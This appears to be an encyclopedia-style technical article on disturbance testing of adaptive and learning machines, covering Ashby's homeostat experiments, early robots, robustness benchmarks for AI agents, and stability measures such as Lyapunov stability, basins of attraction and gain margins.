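# Disturbance Testing of Adaptive and Learning Machines

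## What a disturbance test is

A disturbance test is an experiment in which someone deliberately pushes a working machine out of its normal condition, or changes something it depends on, and records whether and how it recovers. A disturbance is any change the tester makes to the machine or its surroundings; many papers call it a perturbation. Testers use the method mainly on machines that adjust themselves while running or that learned their behaviour from data, because inspecting such a machine at rest gives little idea of how it will act when conditions change. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tested a self-adjusting electrical device, the homeostat, in this way in 1948. Control engineers, who design automatic regulators for systems such as aircraft and furnaces, made the method quantitative, and researchers now apply it to robots, neural networks, language models and AI agents.

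Take a room on a cold day, with a thermostat at 20°C. Someone opens the window. The air cools, a switch in the thermostat closes, the heater comes on and the air warms up again. The state of this system is the set of values that its changing quantities have at one moment: the air temperature, and whether the heater is on. A parameter is a quantity that affects how the state changes but itself stays fixed, or nearly so, such as the 20° setting or the power of the heater. The loop from temperature to switch to heater and back to temperature is feedback. An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave unless something disturbs it. (Real thermostats hover around the setting in a small, regular oscillation, which for most purposes counts as the same thing.)

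A disturbance can change a system's state or its parameters. Opening the window for a minute and then shutting it changes only the room's state, because the room is colder but works as it did before. Leaving the window open changes a parameter, because heat leaks out faster from then on, and the room may now settle at 18° even with the heater at full power. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, thought it hardly possible to overrate this difference, and much of what follows depends on it.

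"Essential variable" is Ashby's term for a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive or count as working. For the room, it might be air temperature, with limits of 17° and 23°. If the temperature stays in that range while the window is open, the room is robust to an open window. If it falls to 12° and then climbs back to 19°, the room is not robust to an open window, but it does recover.

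### The parts of a test

Ashby based his whole method on one operation. The experimenter brings the system to a chosen state, holds selected quantities fixed, releases the rest, and records what happens. A disturbance test adds some further record-keeping to this operation.

The tester first has to name the quantity to protect. For animals, Ashby proposed finding the essential variables by experiment. The experimenter would start the animal from many different states and see which large displacements fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) asked how an essential variable could go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense the variable was essential if the organism lived. Ashby's scheme partly answers this, because he placed the limits that trigger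 a corrective change well inside the limits of survival. A tester can likewise set two limits, one where performance stops being acceptable and another where the run is lost.

The test also needs a baseline, which is a run of the same machine from the same starting state without the disturbance. Without a baseline, nobody can tell the effect of the disturbance from the machine's ordinary variation. Ashby pointed out that nobody can test a thermostat's stability if some other interference keeps upsetting it. If a machine has built-in randomness, as many learned systems do, a baseline takes many runs.

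The tester needs to state the kind, size and duration of the disturbance. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a pencil standing on its flat end, which may return after a tilt of 1° but fall after a tilt of 5°. Calling the pencil "stable" is therefore incomplete without giving the tilt. People often leave out the disturbance, usually without causing confusion, because others know what they mean. An engineer who calls a radio circuit stable means that it is stable under ordinary voltage fluctuations, not under a stroke of lightning. People don't share such an understanding of an unfamiliar machine, so current benchmarks specify the disturbance explicitly. In *OmniPiano* (2026), where simulated robot hands play the piano, the tester sets a separate distribution, magnitude and frequency for each disturbance, and can apply several at once.

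Ashby imagined a buyer comparing two heated water-baths, each exposed for a day to similar doses of heat and cold. The buyer can work out when each dose arrived from the worse bath's temperature trace, but not from the better bath's, which is nearly flat. The bath with the flatter trace is better because a good regulator blocks disturbances before they reach the essential variable, here the temperature. However, a trace can also be flat because the disturbance never reached the bath, so the tester should log the disturbance as applied, and preferably the work the heater did against it.

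Last, the test needs a rule for what counts as recovery, which the tester should write down before the run. For example, Ashby's thermostat, set at 37° and displaced to 40°, might pass if its temperature then stays between 36° and 40°. The rule should also set a deadline for recovery. It must refer to the quantity being protected, because returning to an old state is not good in itself. Ashby's example of undesirable stability is burning petrol, which tends to return to burning after a half-successful attempt to put it out.

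### Resisting, returning and changing the rules

A machine can survive a disturbance in three ways. It can resist, so that the protected quantity hardly moves. It can bring the quantity back by fixed rules after it has moved, as happens with the room's temperature when the heater comes on. Or it can bring the quantity back by changing its own rules, altering its parameters until it finds some that work. In *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, which is about wireless networks, Bennis (2025) calls these resistance, elasticity and plasticity.

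Whether a system seems to resist a disturbance or return after it depends partly on how closely one looks. Ashby compared the tortoise, whose shell passively stops a blow, with a fencer who wears no armour and parries. If one recorded only their blood volumes, neither would show a change. Similarly, a room with a fast thermostat and a strong heater is hard to tell from one with thick walls unless one also measures fuel use.

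Telling fixed rules from changing rules is harder, and no amount of detail in the temperature record will do it if the tester only gives the machine a push. Ashby's example was an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps that roll the plane. Write $x$ for the angle of roll, $k$ for the strength of the pilot's correction, and $c$ for the wiring, which is $+1$ if the ailerons are connected properly and $-1$ if they are connected in reverse. In the simplest possible model the roll changes at the rate

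$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ckx,$$

so an initial roll $x_0$ becomes $x_0e^{-ckt}$ after time $t$. With $k = 0.5$ per second and proper wiring, a roll of 1° shrinks to about 0.08° in five seconds.

A second pilot starts with the same $k$ as the first but draws a new value at random, positive or negative, whenever the roll is past 10° and still growing. After a push of 1°, the two planes trace exactly the same curve because the roll never triggers a change in $k$.

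When the wiring is reversed, the 1° roll grows in both planes and passes 10° after about 4.6 seconds. The fixed pilot keeps pushing the wrong way, in Ashby's words, "to the very end", while the other pilot draws a new $k$. If the new $k$ is positive, the roll keeps growing and the pilot draws again. The first negative $k$ makes $ck$ positive, and the plane levels out. The tester can then check the result by restoring the original wiring. A pilot that has changed its settings is now wrongly adjusted for that wiring, so the roll should grow again before the pilot recovers.

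Di Paolo describes a robot that recovered from a reversal of this sort. Simulated evolution had produced robots that moved towards a light with their sensors the normal way round, but it had never selected them for coping with swapped sensors. Their internal connections changed whenever a neuron's activity went too high or too low. Swapping a robot's left and right sensors made it internally unstable, its connections began to change, and eventually it approached the light again.

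The second pilot can also be described as following a fixed rule, "if the roll is past 10° and growing, draw again". Ashby conceded that if the settings are counted among the changing quantities, the self-adjusting machine obeys a single unchanging law, just as the ordinary one does. Di Paolo likewise allows two descriptions, either one complex regulator that copes with two sorts of disturbance, or a simple regulator that reorganises itself when it fails. So "changing its own rules" only has a definite meaning once the tester has said which quantities count as settings. This choice seems to be more a matter of convenience than of fact, but the tester has to make it before anyone can interpret the result.

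Reversal also does not show how the machine found its new settings. The homeostat found its new settings by stepping through values taken from a table of random numbers, so plasticity does not always require a learned internal model of the world, with which an agent can imagine failures and plan for them. Bennis holds that it does, and that may be true of the networks Bennis has in mind.

### What a tester can disturb

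Learned machines can be disturbed in more places. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on examples or in practice runs. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. When connected to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, it can work as an AI agent.

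In machines of this kind a tester can disturb:

- The state. A tester can shove a walking robot, or start it in an awkward pose, as *OmniPiano* does with the position of each hand. For a language model the state includes the text so far, so inserting a wrong sentence is the equivalent of a shove.
- The surroundings, by changing the wind, the friction of the floor or the pull of gravity.
- The body. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks, give the example of lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 after training.
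- The internal signals. The tester can add noise to a sensor reading before it reaches the policy, alter a command before the motors carry it out, or change the activations directly.
- The weights, usually through further training, sometimes by deleting or scrambling some of them.
- The tools. A search can return an error, or a tool's description can change between one call and the next.

Gu and colleagues instead group the robot's body and its workspace under one heading, the environment, because a longer torso and a slippery floor both alter what happens after a given action. Separating the two is still useful for finding out what broke. Gu and colleagues also distinguish random disturbances from adversarial ones, in which an opponent chooses whatever will do the most harm within set bounds. In one of their set-ups, a language model acted as the opponent and fed the agent false readings.

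Results on one kind of disturbance carry over to others only loosely. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 17 methods for training policies to withstand disturbances and ran tests under 273 settings. Policies trained with these methods did better on average than those trained the standard way, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew stronger. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. A test that disturbs the sensors is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will handle a change in the floor, even if its training method was designed for such changes.

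### How this differs from a fixed set of questions

A disturbance test measures the difference in a machine's performance with and without a known change. The more common way to evaluate an AI system is to give it a fixed list of questions or tasks and count the correct answers, which measures how well it does under the conditions in that list. A machine with a high score may lose far more of it when disturbed than one that started lower.

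Some benchmarks turn existing tests into disturbance tests. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) alters 199 tasks from five tool-use test sets in controlled ways and uses each original task as the baseline for its altered versions. It includes only single-turn tasks with one correct tool call, which makes scoring simple and is a reasonable way to measure robustness. But an agent that gets one turn has little chance to notice and fix a problem, so the design is of little use for measuring recovery.

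Longer tasks give the machine that chance, because each action changes what it meets next. Even then, a single score can hide the recovery. Gu and colleagues, like most researchers who train agents by reward, judge a policy by the total reward it collects over a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each worth up to one point. A policy that drops to zero for 20 steps after a disturbance and then returns to full performance collects 80 points. So does a policy that earns 0.8 points a step from the beginning and never improves. Only the step-by-step record shows that the first policy recovered and the second did not.

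## Ashby's homeostat and other early machines

Ashby built the homeostat to check by experiment an argument that had until then been purely logical. The machine worked on the same principle as the hypothetical autopilot that redraws its own settings.

The homeostat had four identical units. Each had a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position, and the four angles of deviation were the machine's main variables. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the magnet's position set the voltage on the wire. A valve circuit turned that voltage into a current proportional to the deviation. Each unit sent its current through coils in all four units, including its own, and the coils turned the magnets, so each magnet's position affected all the others.

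On its way to a coil, each current passed through a reversing switch, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it got through. The two together amount to one number per connection, positive or negative. Write $x_i$ for the deviation of magnet $i$ and $a_{ik}$ for the strength with which unit $k$ acts on unit $i$. With enough drag from the water, the magnets move roughly according to

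$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{ik}x_k.$$

For some sets of numbers, all four magnets settle in the centre and resist being pushed away, while for others they move away from it faster and faster.

An operator could set the values of each unit's incoming connections by hand or leave them to the unit's stepping switch, which had 25 positions, each giving different values. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers rather than choosing ones that worked. The four switches together had $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations of positions. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, its current became strong enough to close a relay, and the unit's switch advanced one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

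Ashby called a machine of this kind ultrastable. It has a fast feedback loop, here from magnet to magnet, and a slow one that changes the fast loop's settings only when an essential variable leaves its limits. The slow loop discards any settings that carry the magnets to the 45° limit and keeps any that do not. It doesn't compare settings or work out which connection is at fault. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) still uses a slow loop this way, to restructure an artificial memory when the fast loop fails, and *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) applies ultrastability to fungi.

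The machine may keep a poor setting. For example, a magnet might come to rest at 40°, where a light knock would carry it over the limit. Ashby argued that small random knocks are useful because they tend to weed out such settings and leave those that hold the magnets near the centre. The possibility of a poor setting is also a good reason to push the magnets again after an apparent recovery, as Ashby did in most of the tests.

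### Pushes and reversals

The simplest test used one unit, feeding back into itself through its stepping switch. The equation reduces to $dx/dt = ax$, the same as the autopilot's with $a$ in place of $-ck$, so the magnet is stable only if $a$ is negative. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it came back. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, which changed the sign of $a$. The magnet moved past 45°, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to suit the reversed connection, so the magnet returned to the centre. A second push confirmed that it was stable there. Ashby then reversed the connection again, which made the new value unsuitable. The switch went through three more unsuitable values, and the fourth brought the magnet back.

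If half the values on a switch have the right sign, a blind search succeeds at the first step half the time and needs four or more steps one time in eight. Taking one step after the first reversal and four after the second would therefore not be unusual by chance. There is no evidence in the record that going through the first reversal helped the machine handle the second.

With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2 by hand and left the effect of 2 on 1 to the stepping switch. Call these connections $a$ and $b$, and suppose for simplicity that each magnet also damps its own motion at a rate $s$. Solutions of the form $e^{\lambda t}$ then require

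$$(\lambda + s)^2 = ab.$$

If $ab$ is negative, the magnets swing back and forth and the swings die away. If $ab$ is positive and larger than $s^2$, one solution grows without limit. Reversing $a$ by hand can therefore make a stable pair unstable, and reversing $b$ makes it stable again. The record shows the machine making this correction. Before the reversal, pushing magnet 2 up made magnet 1 go up, and afterwards the same push made it go down. After the first reversal the machine again needed one switch change, and after a second it needed three.

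Three units connected in a ring also compensated for a reversed connection by changing a different one. Magnet 1 acted on 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 1. At first 2 followed 1, 3 followed 2, and 3 pushed 1 in the opposite direction, so the signs around the ring were $+,+,-$ and their product was negative. Ashby reversed the connection from 2 to 3, giving $+,-,-$, and the magnets became unstable. The stepping switch, which controlled only the connection from 1 to 2, stepped until it had reversed that connection. With both connections reversed, the signs were $-,-,-$, and the negative product made the ring stable again.

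### The glass fibre and the trainer

Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of until the machine was finished, because a sceptic could object that the designer of a machine with reversible connections must have had reversals in mind. One was to join the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The three connected units had been stable, but the fibre made them unstable. The switches stepped until they reached values that made the units stable with the fibre in place, and a push confirmed that they were. Ashby then gently lifted the fibre away, and the machine became unstable again.

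Ashby's equations for the joined magnets explain the relapse. The pair moves as one magnet, and its effect on itself depends only on the sum $a_{11}+a_{12}+a_{21}+a_{22}$. Suppose the switches settle at $a_{11}=1$, $a_{22}=-3$ and zero for the other two. The sum is $-2$, so the joined pair returns to the centre. Without the fibre, magnet 1 is affected only by its own $a_{11}=1$, which drives it away from the centre. The machine's stability depended on the fibre, and only removing the fibre could show this. A broken connection is another unusual condition under which the homeostat can search for stable switch settings, and *Mortal Computation* (2023), a review of computing modelled on living things, describes the homeostat as adapting to a cut wire.

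In the last of these tests Ashby acted as a "trainer". When he moved magnet 1, magnet 2 had to move the opposite way. If it moved the same way, Ashby punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit, which set the switches stepping. The machine gave the forbidden response on the first two trials and was punished each time. It gave the right response on the next three.

The punishment only made the machine draw again, and carried no information about the right response. Ashby counted the trainer as part of the system, one more link in the feedback, so "punishing" a response just meant arranging for it to be unstable. This view probably accounts for everything the homeostat did. It may not account for the training of animals, since Ashby admitted that reward in mammals involves specialised mechanisms that the theory left out.

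### What these tests proved

Ashby published single tracings, described as typical, with no count of successes and failures. They prove that a machine can compensate for a fault its designer did not foresee, without any component that represents the fault, but we can't learn from them how often it would succeed. Ashby thought that anyone who saw how the machine worked would see that the adjustment was inevitable. He was right as long as a workable combination exists and the machine survives long enough to reach it.

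The fixed autopilot fails on a plane with reversed ailerons, and a homeostat could rescue the plane only if both conditions held. No homeostat ever flew, but Ashby thought one with a gyroscope could in principle correct a roll. He also wrote that an ultrastable pilot could "safely" be connected to the ailerons at random. "Safely" seems too generous, since the plane would keep rolling through every wrong setting, and a homeostat held each one for two or three seconds. Engineers have since tried adaptive controllers on real aircraft with failures injected in flight. The designer does gain a shorter specification. By Ashby's count, an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters, while an ultrastable one needs about six items specified and has to find the rest by searching.

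Ashby acknowledged other weaknesses. The homeostat could not detect danger in advance, so it would not have avoided a harmless-looking position of the magnets that released a spring and dragged them all off centre. Each trial also had to last long enough for a good setting to take effect, but not so long that a bad one did damage. Ashby argued that animals fail in the same ways. This supports the homeostat as a model of the brain, but the weaknesses still matter to anyone who wants a machine that works.

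The homeostat was plainly worse than an animal in two respects. It either succeeded all at once or failed, with no gradual improvement. It also retained nothing from earlier adaptations, so after adapting to condition A and then to condition B, it had to adapt to A again from scratch. Ashby partly avoided this second problem in one test by reversing a connection back and forth. The machine kept stepping through settings until it reached one that was stable both ways, after which further reversals triggered no more changes. However, a setting that suits both conditions is rarer than one that suits a single condition.

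### How long the search takes

Ashby calculated how much rarer stable settings become as the number of environments grows. If one setting in ten is stable in any given environment, independently of its stability in the others, a setting that is stable in all $N$ environments turns up on average once in $10^N$ draws. If finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average, finding one for all $N$ takes $10^{N-1}$ seconds. The average wait is 100 seconds for three environments and about 300 billion years for twenty.

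More variables cause the same trouble. Let each of $N$ variables have a probability $p$ of becoming stable in any second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the average wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{p^N}.$$

With $p = \tfrac12$ and $N = 1000$ this is about $3\times10^{291}$ centuries. If the variables can settle one after another, each staying settled while the next begins, the wait is only $N/p = 2000$ seconds, a little over half an hour. If they settle independently and all at the same time, the last of them is done after about eleven seconds. (Ashby printed eight minutes and half a second for these two cases, apparently after multiplying by $p$ instead of dividing. It makes no difference to the argument.)

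The difficulty comes from requiring everything to be right at once. Ashby's remedy was to loosen the connections, so that parts of the machine could adapt separately and keep what they had gained. But parts with no connections at all can't coordinate, and much of the rest of *Design for a Brain* looks for arrangements between full connection and complete independence.

The homeostat's four units were too few to check these calculations. Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, programmed a homeostat with up to ten variables and repeated two of the tests: the back-and-forth reversal, where one setting has to work both ways, and the trainer.

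| Test | Variables | Runs | Runs that adapted | Average switch changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal back and forth | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Reversal back and forth | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Reversal back and forth | 7 | 5 | 2 | about 20 |
| Trainer | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Trainer | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Trainer | 10 | 9 | 0 | – |

The nine failed runs with ten variables took 17 hours of computer time. Capehart took the results to show the exponential growth that Ashby had predicted. They clearly show growth, but the runs are few, and the averages seem to cover only the runs that adapted before the program stopped. Leaving out the longest searches makes the growth look slower than it was, by an unknown amount.

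Self-damping mattered as much as size. In all the runs with four or more variables, Capehart had made each unit's effect on itself negative. When the signs of these self-effects were random, only one of nine four-variable machines passed the reversal test, and none of nine passed the trainer test. This is consistent with Ashby's calculation that a random pair of variables is stable with probability 1/4, but with probability 3/4 if each variable damps itself. Capehart also gave the program a memory that stored each successful set of connections under the type of input it had dealt with, so the machine did not have to start over when that type came back.

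In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) used a homeostat to steer a simulated robot. Adding units lengthened the time the homeostat took to reach equilibrium, and removing connections between units shortened it. These results support both Ashby's diagnosis and the remedy.

The growth need not be catastrophic, though. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, simulated 1,000 homeostats of each of several types, with between 4 and 50 units. In one version, a unit whose output left its target range drew a new rule for turning input into output. Larger networks and those with narrower target ranges were less likely to have settled by a given time, but almost all had settled after about 30 steps. This is probably because the units could succeed more or less one by one, since each unit's output had a ceiling and a floor, and no single input had much effect in a large network. In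 another version, the units could redraw only the strengths of their incoming connections. Some units never settled, because their fixed input-output rule couldn't produce an acceptable output from any input.

Williams then disturbed the networks that used the more flexible units, adding random amounts or a steady oscillation to their inputs. The networks adapted to both. Sometimes a disturbance to one unit upset its neighbours and spread through the network before it settled again. In a further test, one unit had to give a high output when an outside signal was high and a low output when it was low. The network managed this when every unit received the signal directly, but it had great difficulty when the signal had to travel through other units to reach the output. Units that keep their output steady whatever their input are bad at passing signals on, and a test that rewards only steadiness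 would miss this weakness.

### Tortoises and a mouse

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep. The tortoises he built in the late 1940s kept moving even when undisturbed. Each was a small three-wheeled vehicle under a loose shell, with a light sensor that turned with the steering wheel. In the dark the steering kept turning, and the tortoise wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the turning, so the tortoise headed towards it, and a very bright one made it turn away. When the shell touched something, a switch closed and the circuit began to oscillate, which made the tortoise push and turn alternately until it was clear. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive. The bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch then attracted it instead of repelling it, so it could go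 in and recharge.

Walter disturbed the tortoises by putting obstacles in their way, moving lights, and letting them meet mirrors and each other. The evidence was mostly description, along with long-exposure photographs in which a candle on the shell traced the path. It shows that a machine with a few fixed rules can get round an obstacle it has never met, but not how often the tortoises got stuck. The tortoises did not change their own rules as the homeostat did. Their response to light shifted as the battery weakened, but Walter had arranged the direction of that shift beforehand.

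Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a maze-solving machine at Bell Laboratories around 1950 and demonstrated it to other scientists in 1951. In its best-known version, a magnet under the floor moved a toy mouse through a maze of 25 squares with removable walls. For each square, a set of relays stored the direction in which the mouse had last left it. The mouse first moved by trial and error until it reached the goal, then followed the stored directions straight there on its second run.

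Shannon disturbed both the mouse's state and its surroundings. When he placed the mouse on a square it had already visited, it went directly to the goal. On an unfamiliar square, it explored until it reached a familiar one and went on from there. When he moved a wall, the mouse followed its old route until it hit the wall, then explored again and overwrote the directions that no longer worked. It kept its directions for the unaffected squares, so it could replace part of its memory without losing the rest, which the homeostat could not do. After some changes, the old directions led the mouse in a circle that missed the goal. It would have circled forever, so Shannon added a counter that forced it to explore again after a set number of moves.

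Like Walter's, these were demonstrations before an audience. That matters less for the mouse, because a relay machine always does the same thing from the same starting state, so repeating a run would add little. A systematic test would have tried many rearrangements of the walls to look for others that trapped the mouse. None of these demonstrations involved deliberately damaging a machine, as experimenters later did with early learning networks.

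### Robots with their eyes swapped

In *Design for a Brain* Ashby had imagined a homeostat on wheels that sought out bright places. Battle later built one and described it in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Two units drove the left and right motors, with no direct connection between them, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot. If the light fell below a minimum, or a motor command reached its limit, the robot drew new connections at random. It tried each set of connections for three seconds at a time, and Battle counted a set as stable if it lasted a full minute. One such set made the robot circle the lamp backwards about once every 6.7 seconds.

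Many of the other stable solutions, however, made the robot spin on the spot. This satisfied the rule, because a robot that stays where it is keeps its light level constant, but the rule was a poor substitute for seeking light. Fixed routines also helped the robot by backing it away from collisions and returning it to a standard position when it strayed too far. Battle calculated that the connections that produced the orbit could balance with the lamp on one side of the robot but not on the other, so they depended on which way round its sensors were. An online simulation, *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, lets visitors swap a similar robot's eyes and see whether it adapts, with a warning that it may get stuck in "a degenerate cycle".

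Di Paolo had dealt with this gap between staying stable and doing the job in 2000, in the experiment with the simulated robot that recovered after its left and right light sensors were swapped. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (Santos, Husbands and Froese, 2010) explains that Di Paolo modelled the experiment on work by the psychologist James Taylor, in which people adapted to spectacles that distorted their view. Simulated evolution had favoured robots that approached lights and also kept the activity of their neurons within limits. As a result, a robot's neural activity usually stayed within those limits when it was approaching the light, but not when it was failing to.

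Santos and colleagues used the same kind of mechanism. In one of their rules, the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \delta\,\eta_{ji}\,p_i\,z_j z_i.$$

Here $z_j$ and $z_i$ are the outputs of the two neurons, $\eta_{ji}$ is a rate set by evolution, and $\delta$ keeps the connection within its permitted range. The factor $p_i$ is zero while neuron $i$ stays within its limits, and this switches the rule off. The rule is the homeostat's slow loop with gradual adjustments instead of random jumps. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014), which looks for similar behaviour in internet traffic, treats Di Paolo's rule as a new version of ultrastability because instability triggers adaptation in both.

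The weakness of such a rule is that it does not refer to the light. If a robot's neurons become stable while it drives in circles, the changes stop and it keeps circling. Recovery depends on the link between inner stability and approaching the light, which was not guaranteed to hold after the swap.

Santos and colleagues tested a simulated three-neuron robot whose sensors switched sides every 250 seconds during a 15,000-second run. At first the robot approached the light only with normal vision, and it mostly turned on the spot when its sensors were swapped. Over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, its performance with swapped sensors rose from near zero, while its performance with normal vision stayed high. Averages over 10,000 runs of the best robot showed the same pattern.

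This is weaker evidence about unforeseen disturbances than Di Paolo's experiment, because the swaps were part of the robot's evolution. The scoring even rewarded robots for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and succeeding in the second, so Santos and colleagues had selected for the slow recovery. More surprisingly, once the robot had adapted, one set of connections served both kinds of vision, much like the homeostat setting that was stable both ways, and the robot could switch between them without its neurons leaving their limits. Under normal vision it still approached the light as well as before, but its neurons and motors now followed a different pattern.

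## How recovery and stability are measured

Ashby judged recovery from a tracing that showed whether the magnet returned to the centre after a push. To compare two machines, or to decide whether one is fit for use, a tester also needs to know how hard a push a machine can recover from, how long recovery takes, and how much confidence a given number of successful trials justifies.

One small example is enough to illustrate most of the measures. Suppose a machine has a single state variable $x$, which changes at the rate

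$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x(x-0.2)(x-1).$$

The right-hand side is zero at 0, 0.2 and 1, so these are the equilibria. If $x$ starts above 0.2 it moves to 1, and if it starts below 0.2 it moves to 0. Here 1 represents normal operation and 0 a shutdown. The equilibrium at 0.2 is a threshold, because a machine exactly there stays there, but the slightest push sends it toward normal operation or shutdown.

### Staying close and coming back

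The usual definition of stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An equilibrium is stable if the state stays as close to it as anyone cares to demand, provided that it starts close enough. In symbols, which syscop's *Stability* sets out, the equilibrium $x_e$ is stable if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

$$|x(0)-x_e| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |x(t)-x_e| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t>0.$$

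Here $\delta$ limits how far from $x_e$ the state may start, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far from $x_e$ it may move. The state does not have to return to $x_e$. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense, although it swings forever after a push. The point $x_e$ is asymptotically stable if it is stable and $x(t)$ approaches it over time from every starting point close enough to it. In the example, 0 and 1 are both asymptotically stable.

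A small enough push has only a small effect on a Lyapunov stable machine, and if the machine is asymptotically stable, the effect also dies away. Neither property specifies how small the push must be, so trials alone can't settle whether a machine has either one. A machine that fails a trial might still pass with a smaller push, and no finite number of passes covers every possible small push. Proving that a machine has or lacks either property requires a mathematical model of it.

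The region of attraction, also called the basin of attraction, is the set of all states from which a system returns to a given equilibrium. It determines how large a push the system can recover from. For the working state of the example, the region is everything above 0.2. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) picture a marble on a hilly track under honey. The marble rolls back if someone moves it within its valley, but not if they move it over a crest. A tester who knows the region can tell which displacements the system will recover from without trying them.

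Finding it is the hard part. Lyapunov's method, which Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior* describes, avoids following individual paths. One looks for a function $V(x)$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system runs, like the height of a marble rolling into a bowl. For the example, try $V=(x-1)^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2x(x-0.2)(x-1)^2,$$

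which is negative for every $x$ above 0.2 except 1 itself. The standard argument then guarantees a return from any interval centred on 1 in which $V$ keeps falling. The largest such interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8. The guarantee is correct but too cautious, because the machine also returns from 3 or from 30. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* describes this as typical: the 2017 paper notes that such methods give conservative bounds and are inefficient when a system has many variables.

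### Disturbances that do not stop

All of this concerns a push that is over before the recovery begins. Wind, sensor noise and an open window keep acting. Input-to-state stability covers both kinds of disturbance in one inequality. Let $x$ be the deviation from equilibrium and $u$ the disturbance. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, requires that

$$|x(t)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s\le t}|u(s)|\Big).$$

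The first term depends on the initial push and fades to zero with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and shrinks to zero as that maximum does. In the long run, the machine's deviation therefore stays within the bound that $\gamma$ gives for the largest disturbance, regardless of where it started.

A machine can pass every push test and still lack this property. Sontag's example is

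$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\arctan x + u.$$

With $u=0$, $x$ returns to 0 from any distance, but the restoring term never exceeds $\pi/2$ (about 1.57). A steady disturbance of 1 moves the resting point to about 1.6, and one of 1.5 moves it to about 14. With a steady disturbance of 2, there is no resting point and $x$ grows without limit. Similarly, the three-equilibrium machine recovers from a sudden move from 1 to 0.3, but a steady downward push of only 0.11 carries it past the threshold and shuts it down.

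Sontag also describes a robot arm that swings and extends, with a standard type of controller. The arm settles correctly on any fixed target, but some moving targets that stay within limits cause a resonance that makes its motion keep growing. A tester who tried only fixed targets would miss this. For such cases, Sontag has a weaker criterion that bounds the deviation by the total disturbance accumulated over time instead of its peak. The arm and the arctangent machine both meet it, so a strong but brief disturbance does no lasting harm to either.

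If two machines are each input-to-state stable and the first feeds the second, the combination is also input-to-state stable, so a tester can check a chain of parts one at a time. If the second also feeds back to the first, this conclusion also requires their combined amplification to be small enough. The main practical drawback is that the definition only requires some $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to exist. Unless someone works out $\gamma$, the guaranteed limit could be too large to be useful.

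### Gain and phase margins

Engineers can measure how close a feedback loop is to instability without making it unstable. They break the loop at one point, feed in a small sine wave, and record the wave that returns to the other side of the break, repeating this at many frequencies. The gain is the size of the returning wave divided by the size of the original. The phase is the returning wave's shift relative to the original, in degrees, where 360° is a full cycle and a negative value means the wave comes back late. If opening the loop would crash the machine, they can inject the wave with the loop closed and calculate the same quantities from the signals on either side of the injection point, as engineers have done on aircraft in flight.

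Delay can destabilize a feedback loop because a correction that arrives half a cycle late reinforces the error instead of opposing it. If the correction is also at least as large as the error, the oscillation can sustain itself. The complex number $L(i\omega)$ combines the loop's gain and phase at frequency $\omega$, so a gain of 1 with half a cycle of lag is the point $-1$. By the Nyquist criterion, as given in FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis*, a loop that is stable when open is also stable when closed if the curve of $L$ over all frequencies makes no net turns around $-1$.

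The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the curve reaches that point, and the phase margin is the extra lag that would take it there:

$$\text{gain margin} = \frac{1}{|L(i\omega_p)|}, \qquad \text{phase margin} = 180^\circ + \arg L(i\omega_g).$$

Here $\omega_p$ is the frequency at which the phase is $-180^\circ$, and $\omega_g$ is the frequency at which the gain is 1.

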